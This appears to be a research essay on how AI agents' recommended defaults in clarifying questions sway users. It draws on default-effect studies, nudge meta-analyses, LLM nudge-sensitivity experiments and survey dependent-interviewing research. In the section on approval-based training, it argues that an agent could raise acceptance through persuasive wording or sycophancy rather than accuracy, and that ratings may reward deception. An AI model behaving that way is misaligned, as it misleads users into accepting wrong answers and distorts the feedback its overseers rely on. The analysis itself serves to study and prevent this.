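At the moment, an option that the agent considers 55% likely to be right gets the same "(Recommended)" label as one it considers 99% likely, so the person can't tell them apart. Recommendations would be safer if the agent marked an option only when it had good reason to be confident. That works only if its confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, about nine in ten of the recommendations it rates at 90% are right.

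The OR-Clarify results offer some indirect evidence, because an agent that declares itself ready is in effect expressing confidence that it knows enough. With InterOPT and open questions, DeepSeek declared itself ready in 98.8% of runs, and the judge found that it had stopped too early in 40.6%. Since the agent nearly always declared itself ready, a user can learn almost nothing from the declaration.

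However, readiness is a yes/no judgement about a whole problem, and a model might be better at judging a single answer. A model that is well calibrated on one subject may not be on another, as with the animals and diseases in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Developers should therefore check calibration on the kinds of questions their own agent asks.

Developers would also need a source of correct answers other than the person's reply. Suppose the agent's recommendations are right 60% of the time, and people accept all the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 76% of all recommendations. A developer who treats acceptance as proof of correctness will overestimate the agent's accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the error grows as people become less careful. A price list would provide the correct answers for order totals, but preferences again require a comparison group.

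### Testing defaults on simulated users

Most experiments on clarifying questions so far use simulated users, presumably because real people are slow and expensive. But a simulated user that answers from a fixed list of facts can't be swayed by a default. The one in OR-Clarify would give the same answer even if the agent recommended the wrong option. Similarly, the simulated user in *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help users whose preferences emerge gradually, confirms an option only if it fits the preferences in the scenario. If it accepted a wrong option, that would be a fault in the simulation.

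*Beyond expert users* (2026) is more realistic in one respect. Its simulated shopper might start out knowing only that she wants an A-line dress without pockets or a hood. Her preferences about colour and formality become active when the agent asks about them or explains them, so she resembles a person who had no view before the question. However, these preferences appear to be set in advance, so if she prefers black, a recommendation for blue can't change that.

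An agent trained only on users like these could learn to recommend weak guesses, because a wrong recommendation would lead only to a correction. The same agent might do much more damage with people who accept 40% of its wrong defaults.

An alternative is to let a language model simulate the user more freely, so that a default can influence its answers. This works only if the model responds to defaults much as people do, and there is good evidence that models often don't.

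Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had already run with people. The player chooses between baskets of prizes whose contents are hidden, and spends points to look inside. In half of the games in one experiment, the player could accept a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. Several models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, chose it about as often as people did without the offer, but took it nearly every time with the offer.

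The gap was wider for suggestions. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched to it 34% of the time, o3-mini 15% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 13%. So the same model, used as a stand-in for a person, can overstate the effect of a default shown before the person has thought about the question and understate the effect of one shown afterwards.

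Those models are old, but the team's later version of the study, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), again found models far more responsive to nudges than people are. It covered 14 models, including some from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, according to Dolan's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026). Some reasoning models behaved more like people, but inconsistently and with much more computing.

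Small changes in wording also affect a model's response. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models on two games. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, which collapses if the group takes too many. In the other, each player puts between 0 and 30 tokens into a common fund, and everyone loses their contribution if the total falls short of 60. The researchers prefilled a number and followed it with one of four sentences. They measured how much more likely the model was to choose that number than with no default.

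| Gist of the sentence | Increase when taking tokens (percentage points) | Increase when giving tokens (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected, but you can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Prefilled; keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 42 | 15 |
| The system suggests it | 70 | 32 |

The sentence that stressed the player's freedom to choose had the least effect in both games. Individual models varied more than these averages. For example, when the prefilled number was 26, which no sensible strategy would lead to, GPT-5.4 chose it with a probability of 27% after the first sentence and 88% after the second, although the two sentences mean almost the same thing.

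The default had less pull when the models chose from three numbers instead of 31, which is mildly reassuring because coding agents offer only two to four options. It also had less pull when it matched the number the model already preferred, partly because a number that already has an 80% chance of being chosen can gain at most 20 percentage points.

Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off the GPT models' reasoning, looked only at single decisions, and had to leave out Claude and Gemini because the study needed access to the models' probabilities. The models were also playing for themselves, not imitating a user. Still, the results suggest that a developer who chooses between "Recommended" and "Most likely" by trying both on simulated users may simply pick the label that suits one model.

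These studies are also relevant to the agent that asks the question. The prefilled values an agent reads in forms and settings files can influence what it recommends. Suppose someone left a ten percent surcharge in the shop's settings years ago. The agent might recommend $46.20 mostly because of that old value, and the person would take the recommendation for the agent's independent judgement.

### What approval would teach an agent

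Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) notes a concern that such training may reward deception, since users may respond well to it. None of this section's sources reports an experiment that trains an agent on approval and then examines its recommendations, so what follows is an argument about incentives.

A similar problem could arise without any deception. Someone who accepts $46.20 with a keystroke and sees the tests pass will probably rate the exchange highly. If the total is wrong, a customer's complaint arrives weeks after the rating. A neutral question takes more effort to answer, and people are unlikely to reward it for preventing a mistake they never see.

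The earlier acceptance figures show how this could distort training. Suppose the reward is the share of recommendations that people accept, which starts at 76%. The agent could raise it to 92% by being right 87% of the time instead of 60%, or by staying at 60% and wording its recommendations so persuasively that people accept 80% of the wrong ones. Persuasive wording may well be easier to learn than accuracy.

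The agent might also learn to recommend whatever the person seems to expect. If the shop owner mentions that prices haven't changed in years, "$42 (Recommended)" will please them, even if the project's history records a new charge. Cherep and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy, the tendency to say what users want to hear, may partly explain why models follow nudges so readily, and that models may learn it from human feedback.

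Approval could also affect which questions the agent asks. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that questions can raise satisfaction while people check the result less, so an agent might learn to ask about things it hardly needs to know.

Ratings of the questions themselves have a related weakness. Darji and Lutellier had computing students compare their trained model's questions with those of an untrained version. The students preferred the trained model's questions for precision and focus in 68% of cases. The researchers described that quality as including "providing examples to nudge the user" towards a more detailed request. Such examples may well be helpful, but the students were rating questions about requests that another model had written, so they had no project of their own that a misleading example could damage.

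There are pressures in the other direction, because people who repeatedly have to undo an agent's work will rate it lower or stop using it, and experts will immediately notice many of the bad recommendations. Approval is also a more sensible measure for preferences than for facts, since someone who still likes a style of test a year later probably got what they wanted.

Developers could strengthen these pressures by collecting ratings after users have had time to notice mistakes. For factual questions, they could reward the agent for the correctness of the final result, so that it is penalized if the user accepts $46.20 when the listed price is $42. They could also train it on simulated users that accept wrong defaults as often as real people do, which would give it a reason not to recommend a weak guess. To do this, developers would first have to measure how often real people accept wrong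 defaults.

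## Why people keep a preselected option

Nobody seems to have measured how often people accept an agent's wrong defaults, but psychologists and economists have studied preselected options for more than thirty years. In an early example from car insurance, New Jersey drivers got a cheap policy by default and could pay extra for the right to sue after an accident, while Pennsylvania drivers got that right by default and could give it up for a lower premium. Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, report that 20% of the New Jersey drivers bought the right and 75% of the Pennsylvania drivers kept it. The two states differ in other ways, but their drivers' preferences about suing probably don't differ enough to explain this gap.

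### Advice, effort and loss

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three causes of the default effect: endorsement, ease and endowment. An agent's question can involve all three.

Endorsement means people read the default as advice from whoever set it. When an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan, they may infer that it thinks they should save. In an agent's question, the "(Recommended)" label makes the advice explicit. People are less likely to follow advice from someone they distrust, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever designed the choice.

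Keeping the default is easier than changing it. A coding agent's form lists the default first, so someone who finds it acceptable can press Enter without reading the other options or moving the cursor.

Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, so switching feels like giving it up. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size, so the alternatives look worse than they would on a neutral list. A prefilled field has this effect because a person who wants $42 must first delete $46.20. The effect is probably stronger if the agent edits the test before asking "Keep this change?", since saying no then means giving up a passing test.

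Coding agents tend to combine these features, so a person who picks the recommended option may be following the advice or just making the choice that takes the least effort.

An option's position probably has some effect by itself on whether people choose it. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* describes the effect of candidate order on ballots as well documented but small. A small effect can still decide a close election, and it could also lead more people to choose the same database across thousands of projects. But its size suggests that being listed first won't by itself persuade many people who have a reason to choose something else.

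### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people, 41,952 of them from a single study of German electricity customers. Each study compared people who got an option unless they opted out with people who got it only if they opted in. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

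In choices between two options, the share of people who chose an option was on average about 27 percentage points higher when it was the default. For example, if 36 people in 100 choose $46.20 when $42 is the default, about 63 would choose it when $46.20 is the default.

This is the difference between two opposite defaults. A designer deciding whether to add a label needs to know how a default compares with a neutral list, but the researchers excluded studies that made only that comparison. If both defaults shifted choices equally, recommending $46.20 would gain it 13 or 14 points over a neutral list.

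The results behind the average also varied a lot. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. In one of the studies where the default backfired, 52% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when vaccination was the default, compared with 75% when it wasn't (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021, *The Limits of Defaults*). The paper also cites a study in which defaults put off consumers who were sceptical of the seller. An agent might get the same reaction if it recommended a paid service from its own maker.

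To find out why the effects varied, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score each study from 0 to 2 on endorsement (how much the default looked like advice), endowment (how much people would see it as the status quo) and ease. Each point for endorsement added about 0.32 to the effect size, d, and each point for endowment added about 0.31. Ease made no measurable difference.

Effort may still matter, because the studies seldom made one default much harder to refuse than another. Governments sometimes do. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarized statement. The raters also had to guess what participants were thinking, and the result for endowment became borderline in a further statistical check. Still, the evidence gives a designer more reason to worry about labeling an option "Recommended" than about letting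 people accept it by pressing Enter.

### The dispute over publication bias

These averages may be too high because experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. Since 2022, researchers have argued about how much this publication bias distorts the evidence on nudges. A nudge, such as a default or a reminder, changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open.

A meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues covered 447 nudge effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected that average for publication bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections on the same data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* and got between −0.01 and 0.08.

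Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different studies at all. The largest effect on food choices, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it served larger portions. A restaurant owner would learn very little about either change from averaging this effect with that of rearranging a menu. They also point out that publication bias can work in the other direction, because researchers may not test defaults when everyone already expects them to work.

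Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical objection. The corrections assume that the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies that almost half of all nudges backfire. Yet 91% of the effects in the collection are positive. The data fit either a large number of unpublished failures, as the corrections imply, or a pattern in which most nudges have small effects, a few have large ones and hardly any backfire.

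Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects still average between 0.26 and 0.44 in the corrected models. This is less persuasive, because positive effects always have a positive average, even when the full set of effects averages zero. A designer who doesn't know in advance whether a nudge will help or backfire can't expect to get the average positive effect.

This dispute casts less doubt on defaults than on most other nudges. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that provide information or assistance. For the group that includes defaults, their correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues exempted defaults from their doubts, but they cited the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues as the reason, so the exemption doesn't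 independently support that meta-analysis.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own checks for publication bias. One of these suggested that eight studies with large effects were missing and that including them would raise the average effect to 0.80. But such checks can mislead when results vary this much, and the researchers advised caution.

Other reviews also favour defaults. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average effect of 0.58 for defaults, but from only 14 results and with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarizes a study of 78 nudges in food service, in which only the 12 that changed the default worked. These reviews depend on what other researchers chose to run and publish, so repeating a famous experiment with a large sample and a plan fixed in advance is more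 informative.

### The organ donation experiment

In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new US state and had to say whether they would be organ donors. Some read that donating was the default there, others read that not donating was, and the rest had to choose without a default. Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated the experiment as part of a study with 1,920 participants, after publicly registering their plan.

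| Default | Agreed to donate, 2003 | Agreed to donate, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 82% | 73.5% |
| None | 79% | 69.7% |
| Refusal | 42% | 62.5% |

In the original experiment, making consent the default raised the consent rate by only three points, because most people would have agreed anyway. Making refusal the default lowered it by 37 points. A default can therefore change far more when it goes against what people would otherwise choose.

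The replication found the same pattern, but the effects were much smaller. The gap between the two defaults fell from 40 points to 11, or from about 0.86 to 0.24 on the scale used by Jachimowicz and colleagues. The smaller effect is almost the same as the average of 0.23 that *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports for preregistered nudge studies.

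The pattern is partly arithmetic, since a default can change the choices only of people who would otherwise have chosen something else. In the replication, the consent default changed the choices of about 12% of the people who would have refused, and the refusal default changed those of about 10% of the people who would have agreed. These rates are similar, but the refusal default changed more choices overall because more people would otherwise have agreed. In the original experiment, by contrast, the rates were 47% for the refusal default and 14% for the consent default.

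Suppose the right total is $42, and 79 people in 100 would pick it from a neutral list. If the agent labels $46.20 as recommended and the label has as much effect as the refusal default did in 2003, 37 of those 79 people will switch to the wrong answer. With the effect found in the replication, about eight will. If the right total is $46.20 and most people would have picked it anyway, the label changes few answers at either effect size and mainly saves time.

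The difference between these rates matters to designers because, in the earlier calculation, cutting false acceptance from 40% to 10% made defaults the best choice even when mistakes were much more harmful.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated a 2002 experiment on whether people wanted to hear about future health surveys, but found no clear effect of the default. About 61% agreed to be contacted whether contact was the default or not. The wording mattered far more, with 92% agreeing to be contacted when the option was "Notify me" and 29% when it was "Do NOT notify me". Most people agreed with either wording, which looks like acquiescence. An agent's designer could therefore remove every preselected answer and still get misleading replies from a badly worded question.

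### When keeping the default is sensible

Callaway and colleagues (2023) explain default effects as the result of people using limited time and attention about as well as they can. Before comparing options, a person has to decide how much comparing is worthwhile. A default changes that decision because it offers an acceptable answer for almost no effort. The person should keep comparing only while a little more thought is likely to improve the choice enough to justify the effort.

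The value of information also applies to a person's decision to accept a default. Suppose the agent recommends having the test calculate the total from the tax rate. Comparing this with the alternative would take the person three minutes, and choosing the better option would save only one minute over the life of the project. A person who presses Enter straight away has made a good decision, even if the other option was slightly better.

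In the basket game that Cherep and colleagues gave to language models, some of the human players who took the default basket presumably decided, similarly, that looking inside the others wasn't worth the points.

White and colleagues tested how defaults affect choices when thinking is harder. In one experiment, 119 people had to imagine giving a ten-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. With two seconds to decide, 73% gave when giving was the default and 31% gave when it wasn't. With unlimited time, 50% and 57% gave, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment with 222 people, the gap between the two default conditions was 54 points with two seconds and 17 points with unlimited time.

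People with unlimited time took only about six seconds on average, so a few extra seconds may be enough to weaken a default. But they were only deciding whether to keep or give away ten cents, and comparing two databases takes longer. Some people in the two-second group may also have wanted to switch but failed to click in time. Two earlier studies by other researchers found that decision time made no difference, although White and colleagues suspect that even the quick decisions in those studies were too slow to show the effect.

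People can reasonably keep a default when they have reason to think that whoever set it knows more about the question and wants the same result, and when checking would take more effort than it is likely to save. It also makes sense to defer more on small matters than on large ones. An agent that has read the whole project often knows more than its user about which library the other files use, but not about what the client agreed to over the phone.

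A person can reason well and still accept too many wrong answers if they misjudge the agent's accuracy. Suppose a wrong total wastes five minutes, and looking up the right one in the price list takes one minute. If the agent is right 90% of the time, checking prevents an average loss of 30 seconds, so it isn't worth a minute. But the agent in the earlier example asks mostly when it is unsure, and its recommendations are right only 66% of the time. Checking would then prevent an average loss of 102 seconds, so a person who skips it because they trust the agent's overall record loses a net 42 seconds per question.

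People who defer sensibly should therefore follow the label less often when the agent has a poor record on similar questions, when a mistake would be expensive, or when the price list is already open on the screen. If they accept $46.20 just as often in all these cases, or when they know that the agent picked its recommendation at random, they are showing a bias. Endowment is also hard to defend as good reasoning, because filling in a total beforehand doesn't make it more likely to be right.

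What a designer should do depends on whether people keep a default through reasoning or by mistake. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) show that these two explanations can lead to opposite policies, either choosing a default that few people will want to change or making people choose for themselves. An agent would then either improve its recommendations or offer neutral options. Designers can't tell which is better by counting how often people accept the recommendation.

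Good defaults can also have wider benefits. *The Double Dividend of Nudges* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with two tasks, in which high-quality defaults improved people's choices in the task they applied to. The defaults also had substantial positive indirect effects, probably because people had more attention left for other things. A developer who accepts a good recommendation about test style may have more attention for the order total, unless the two questions look so alike that the developer answers both with the same quick keystroke.

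### From pension forms to a developer's screen

Some of the best-known evidence that people keep defaults comes from pensions. White and colleagues cite a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrolment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. But an employee who ignores the form gets the default, so some of the 86% may never have thought about the choice. A developer using Claude Code, by contrast, normally has to answer before the agent continues. The pension result is therefore a better guide to agents that act on a default when nobody replies than to agents that wait for an answer.

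The organ donation experiment is closer in form to an agent's question, because participants had to submit an answer. But donation is a moral and personal question, and many people have a view on it before they see the form. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and suggested that people may hold weaker preferences about what they buy. By that reasoning, an experienced developer with firm opinions about tests would tend to resist a recommendation about them, while someone building a first website would probably accept whichever database the agent suggests.

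The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) similarly concludes that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option. That is reassuring when an agent asks about a preference, but existing preferences offer little protection when it asks about a fact. Someone who has forgotten that the right total is $42 has no preference for that number that could make them resist a default of $46.20.

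The studies of donation and pensions also count how many people keep the default, but most of these choices have no known correct answer. The studies therefore can't show how often people would accept a false statement that they could have checked. A developer may be more careful with an order total than with a donation form, since a customer could later complain about the total. Or the developer may be less careful, because the agent has read the code, while the default on a state's registration form isn't based on information about the person filling it in.

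Asking a question on a screen probably doesn't change the effect of a default much. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear difference between online and offline defaults, or between laboratory and field experiments. The audience may matter more. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues describe a default that researchers tested on 11 groups of people, with effects ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9. A company that tests its "(Recommended)" label only on its own engineers could easily find a very different effect among its customers.

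Developers also see many more defaults than most people in these experiments. An employee joins a pension plan once, while someone working with an agent may answer several questions an hour and find out later which recommendations were good. In *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, Roth, Waldman and Erev gave people 100 chances to accept a recommended default. The default was always the more attractive option, yet people tended to accept it in one version of the task and avoid it in another.

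Experience doesn't always teach people when to trust a recommendation. A developer might learn to reject an agent's advice to make a backup, because the backup takes ten minutes and on most days nothing goes wrong. Another might see twenty good recommendations in a row and not read the twenty-first, about the price, at all.

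## What survey research found about asking people to confirm an answer

Survey research can sometimes show how often people accept a false statement, which the studies of donation and pensions cannot. Survey researchers ask about facts, such as whether someone received a benefit last year, and in some countries they can check the replies against government records. They have also long had to decide, as an agent's designer must, whether to propose an answer, which makes a question easier but may change the reply.

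### Why survey designers avoid leading questions

A leading question reveals which answer the questioner expects, or makes one answer stand out from the others. "The total should be $46.20, shouldn't it?" is an example. Survey textbooks advise against such questions because people may go along with the interviewer instead of saying what they think.

The early evidence was more mixed than this advice suggests. *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys* (Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen, 1997) describes three earlier studies. One found no more distortion in answers to leading questions than in answers to other questions, and another found that leading questions could get people to report more controversial behaviour. The third, a study of eyewitnesses, found that leading questions made their reports less accurate. These results may not conflict, because a leading question can help when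 the suggested answer is true and the person is reluctant to say it.

Interviewers often ask leading questions without planning to. Smit and colleagues examined transcripts of 654 exchanges. In more than a quarter, interviewers presented the possible answers suggestively, usually while trying to fix a reply that didn't fit any of them. One person, asked about their income, said, "it's not easy but I am not complaining either." The interviewer then offered only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied", and the person chose "dissatisfied". An agent that gets a vague reply to an open question could easily do the same by turning the reply into its own best guess and asking the user to confirm it.

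Smit and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment with 235 people aged 55 or over in a small Dutch town. Interviewers asked people whether they had had to adapt to getting older and waited for a first reply. Some interviewers then offered three of the five possible answers. Others offered only "often" or only "not often", depending on whether the reply sounded like a yes or a no. The rest offered the one answer they thought fitted the reply best.

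| Final answer | Three answers offered | Only "often" or "not often" offered | Interviewer's best fit offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Often | 19% | 33% | 20% |
| Now and then | 46% | 19% | 37% |
| Not often | 6% | 25% | 17% |
| Never | 17% | 15% | 23% |

People tended to choose an answer the interviewer offered. "Often" and "not often" together made up 25% of answers when people heard three options and 58% when they heard only one of those two. The three-option list wasn't neutral either, because it always included "now and then". In the best-fit version, the interviewer guessed the answer from what the person had already said, which makes it the most similar to an agent's recommendation. Few people in that group answered "very often", perhaps because interviewers felt it was impolite to suggest that someone was ageing badly.

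The suggestions also affected answers to a later question. Respondents whose interviewers had followed up by asking about contact with family and friends later gave a median rating of 50 out of 100 for how much ageing had affected such contact, compared with 15 among those who had heard neutral follow-ups. A similar suggestion about money made no difference. There were only ten interviewers, and each used one version throughout, so their styles may explain part of these differences. The experiment shows that suggestions change replies, but not how often suggestions make replies wrong, because nobody knew the true answers.

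### Reading out last year's answer

Despite the advice against leading questions, many surveys deliberately give people an answer before asking the question. Panel surveys interview the same people repeatedly, often once a year, to measure how their lives change. If interviewers ask every question afresh, some people describe the same job differently or forget a benefit they mentioned last time, so the data show changes that never happened.

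Dependent interviewing uses earlier answers to prevent these errors. In the proactive form, the interviewer might remind someone that they were working as a pharmacist last time and ask, "Is this still the case?" This is the survey practice closest to a prefilled clarifying question, because the person hears a specific answer first and can accept it with one word. In the reactive form, the interviewer asks the question again and mentions the old answer only if the new one doesn't seem to fit it. For example, a Canadian survey queries a wage only if it is lower than last year's or more than 10% higher.

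People report far fewer changes when interviewers remind them of their earlier answers. In Al Baghal (2016), *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors on Reporting*, answers in a British panel changed 22.6% of the time when interviewers asked afresh and 11.3% of the time when they gave a reminder. These figures come from different years of the panel, so some of the gap may have other causes, but real changes in people's lives are unlikely to have halved between those years.

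Reminders also help people remember income. In *The Effects of Dependent Interviewing on Responses to Questions on Income Sources*, Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues randomly divided a British panel into three groups and interviewed 1,034 people in 2003. One group picked out the sources they had received from four cards listing pensions, benefits and other income. Interviewers first reminded the proactive group of each source they had mentioned at the previous interview. The reactive group used the cards first, and interviewers then asked about any earlier source they had left out. The table shows the percentage of people who, having reported a source at the previous interview, reported it again.

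| Income source | Asked afresh | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| State retirement pension | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Income support | 82% | 83% | 98% |
| Housing benefit | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Child benefit | 68% | 86% | 93% |
| Working families tax credit | 57% | 68% | 87% |

Hardly anyone forgets a pension they live on. Reminders made more difference for income that is easier to overlook, such as housing benefit, which the government can pay straight to a landlord.

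The extra reports could also have come from people wrongly agreeing that they still received benefits that had stopped. Lynn and colleagues doubted this because the proactive and reactive forms gave similar results, and they thought only the proactive form could lead people to agree automatically. Their argument isn't fully convincing, because the reactive follow-up also names a benefit and asks for a yes or no. Interviewers asked it 131 times, and people said yes 66 times.

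Official records provide better evidence that most of these reports were true. Canadian researchers checked replies to a reactive question about unemployment insurance against tax files and found hardly any false reports. *The Impact of Questioning Method on Measurement Error in Panel Survey Measures* (Lynn, Jäckle and colleagues, 2012) compared both kinds of reminder with questions asked without one, covering six British benefits, and checked the answers against government data. *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) reports that proactive reminders led to far fewer omissions and no more false reports in that comparison.

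Confirming an answer is also less work for people. Someone whose job hasn't changed can skip the questions about it, and someone whose benefits haven't changed doesn't have to find them again among 34 items on the cards. The US Current Population Survey addressed complaints that its interviews were repetitive when it began using reminders about people's jobs.

The British experiment found one possible drawback. Among people who had not mentioned child benefit before, 4% reported it when interviewers asked afresh, but nobody did in the proactive group. Lynn and colleagues had worried that people who had just confirmed their old income would pay less attention to the cards. The difference was clear for only one of eight income sources, so it may be due to chance. Still, an agent's user could similarly confirm three recommended answers and not think to mention a fourth requirement.

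### When the old answer was wrong

These advantages depend on the old answer being right, or on people objecting when it isn't. A mistake in a German panel study let Eggs and Jäckle test whether people object. The study, Labour Market and Social Security, follows households that receive a means-tested unemployment benefit and a comparison group of other households. In its fourth round, a processing error affected 393 households that had said at the previous interview that their benefit had ended. The interviewer wrongly told them that they had reported still receiving it at the previous interview, and then asked, "Until when was this benefit received without interruption?"

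Eggs and Jäckle could link 354 of these households to government records. In 74 cases, the household had been receiving the benefit at the time of the previous interview, so the reminder was accidentally correct, and 92% of respondents accepted it. In the other 280 cases the reminder was false, and 180 respondents (64.3%) still accepted it.

That percentage is a rate of false acceptance, which the earlier calculation called *f* and assumed to be 0.4. If *f* is 0.64 and the agent is right 90% of the time, proposing a default is the best choice only when a mistake would waste between about three and six minutes, compared with about two to ten minutes when *f* is 0.4. If the agent is right 60% of the time, the range shrinks to between 65 and 81 seconds.

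People accepted the reminder more often when it was correct, but acceptance was still a very poor sign that it was correct. About 70% of the linked households accepted the reminder, although it was correct for only 21% of them.

People who had gone on and off the benefit several times around the date of the previous interview accepted the false reminder 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. People were also more likely to accept the reminder when it was nearly true. If their benefit had ended one to three months before that interview, 80% accepted it, compared with 48% if it had ended at least 14 months before.

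Eggs and Jäckle found no clear effect of age, education or interest in the interview on whether people accepted the reminder. People who rounded their figures or skipped questions, which can be signs of satisficing, were no more likely to accept it. More agreeable people seemed more likely to accept it, but this effect was no longer clear after controlling for other personality traits. Eggs and Jäckle concluded that people accepted the reminder mainly because they had trouble remembering, not to save effort. This is plausible, but they may have missed a modest effect of laziness, because they had only 280 cases and relied partly on interviewers' impressions of how interested people were.

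Most people who accepted the false reminder still answered correctly about the present. Of those who accepted it, 12% then misreported whether they currently received the benefit, compared with 1% of those who objected. Most of the others said that the benefit had ended since the last interview, which gave the right current status but left the error about the past. An agent's user may not get a second chance to correct a mistake, because once they accept $46.20, the agent writes it into the test.

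A similar accident happened in the US National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. Interviewers reminded 610 people of the opposite of what they had last reported about a welfare payment, and only a third corrected the interviewer. The researchers had no records to check against here, so some of the reminders may have been true.

In both accidents, the false statement was believable. Eggs and Jäckle expect that people who had never received the benefit would accept a false reminder much less often. But a good agent's wrong guesses are usually believable too, so the high rate may be a better estimate of how often people would accept them than a rate for the general population.

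### Three experiments that found no automatic agreement

*Is that still the same?* (Jäckle and Eckman, 2016) reports three experiments that make reminding people of their earlier answers look much safer. Two used face-to-face interviews in a British panel, and the third was a German telephone survey of 1,325 people. Interviewers read out the old answer, then asked some people "Is this still the case?" and others "Has this changed?" A person who says yes to everything will report too little change with the first wording and too much with the second.

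In Britain, people reported more change when asked "Has this changed?" than with the other wording. But some who reported a change gave their old answer again when asked for the new one. When only answers that differed from the old ones counted as change, the gap between the wordings shrank in one experiment and was no longer clear in the other. In Germany, "Has this changed?" led to fewer reports of change, the opposite of what acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, would cause.

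The researchers also looked for signs of shortcuts among the people most likely to take them. In two of the experiments, they tested people's memory or mental subtraction and measured how agreeable they were. In Germany, they also set quiz questions with tempting wrong answers and checked whether people agreed with contradictory statements elsewhere in the survey. Busy people had a further reason to take shortcuts, because reporting no change let them skip questions. None of these measures showed the pattern that satisficing or acquiescence predicts, and the only clear result among them, for mental subtraction, went in the opposite direction.

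Only the German experiment could be compared with government records. In 85.4% of cases, survey answers matched the records on whether a person's job status or benefits had changed. There was no clear difference in this rate between wordings, or between reminding people of their old answer and asking afresh. But among people who had the same kind of job or benefit in both years, those who heard their old answer and then "Is this still the case?" or "Has this changed?" were more likely to report this correctly than those who were asked afresh.

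All the wordings worked badly for people who had recently started a job or begun to receive a benefit. The survey most often recorded these people as having had the job or benefit in both years. But this error was about as common when interviewers asked people without reminding them of their earlier answer, so the reminders don't seem to be the cause. Jäckle and Eckman recommend "Is this still the case?" as the best wording for panel surveys.

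### How both results can be true

Two German surveys got different results on reminders because they measured different things. Eggs and Jäckle looked at people who had all heard a false reminder, and 64% of them accepted it. Experiments in the other survey found that reminders did no measurable harm, but those reminders repeated what people had actually said, which was still true for most of them.

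Suppose an interviewer reads out old answers to 1,000 people, and 900 of these answers are still correct. If everyone with a correct answer confirms it and 64% of the other 100 people accept their outdated one, the survey records 64 wrong answers. If 10% of people make a mistake when asked afresh, asking all 1,000 afresh produces 100 wrong answers. Reading out the old answers is therefore more accurate overall, even though most people with an outdated answer accept it. But if only 700 of the old answers are still correct, reading them out produces 192 wrong answers, nearly twice as many as asking afresh.

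The form of the question probably matters too. A person can answer no to "Is this still the case?" The question in the accident, "Until when", was worded as if the false statement were true, so people had to interrupt the interviewer and dispute what they had supposedly said. An agent can make the same mistake by asking, "What should I call the new ten percent charge on the receipt?" A shop owner who answers "service charge" has accepted $46.20 without being asked about it.

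The questions also differed in difficulty. Most people know whether they are working full-time now, but it is harder to remember whether a benefit stopped shortly before or shortly after an interview a year ago. Neither study found that lazy or inattentive people were the main problem. If the same is true when agents ask people to confirm an answer, a shop owner who set the price yesterday will probably notice a wrong total, while one who has changed the price four times in three years may accept the wrong total even after trying to remember.

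Al Baghal, which covers one of the British experiments and a later round of the same panel, still reports some evidence of acquiescence. This table shows the percentage of answers that indicated a change, both at first and after interviewers or the web form asked for the new answer.

| Setting and wording | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face, "Is this still the same?" | 9.1% | 7.2% |
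| Face to face, "Has this changed?" | 19.9% | 9.3% |
| Web, "Is this still the same?" | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Web, "Has this changed?" | 6.8% | 3.8% |

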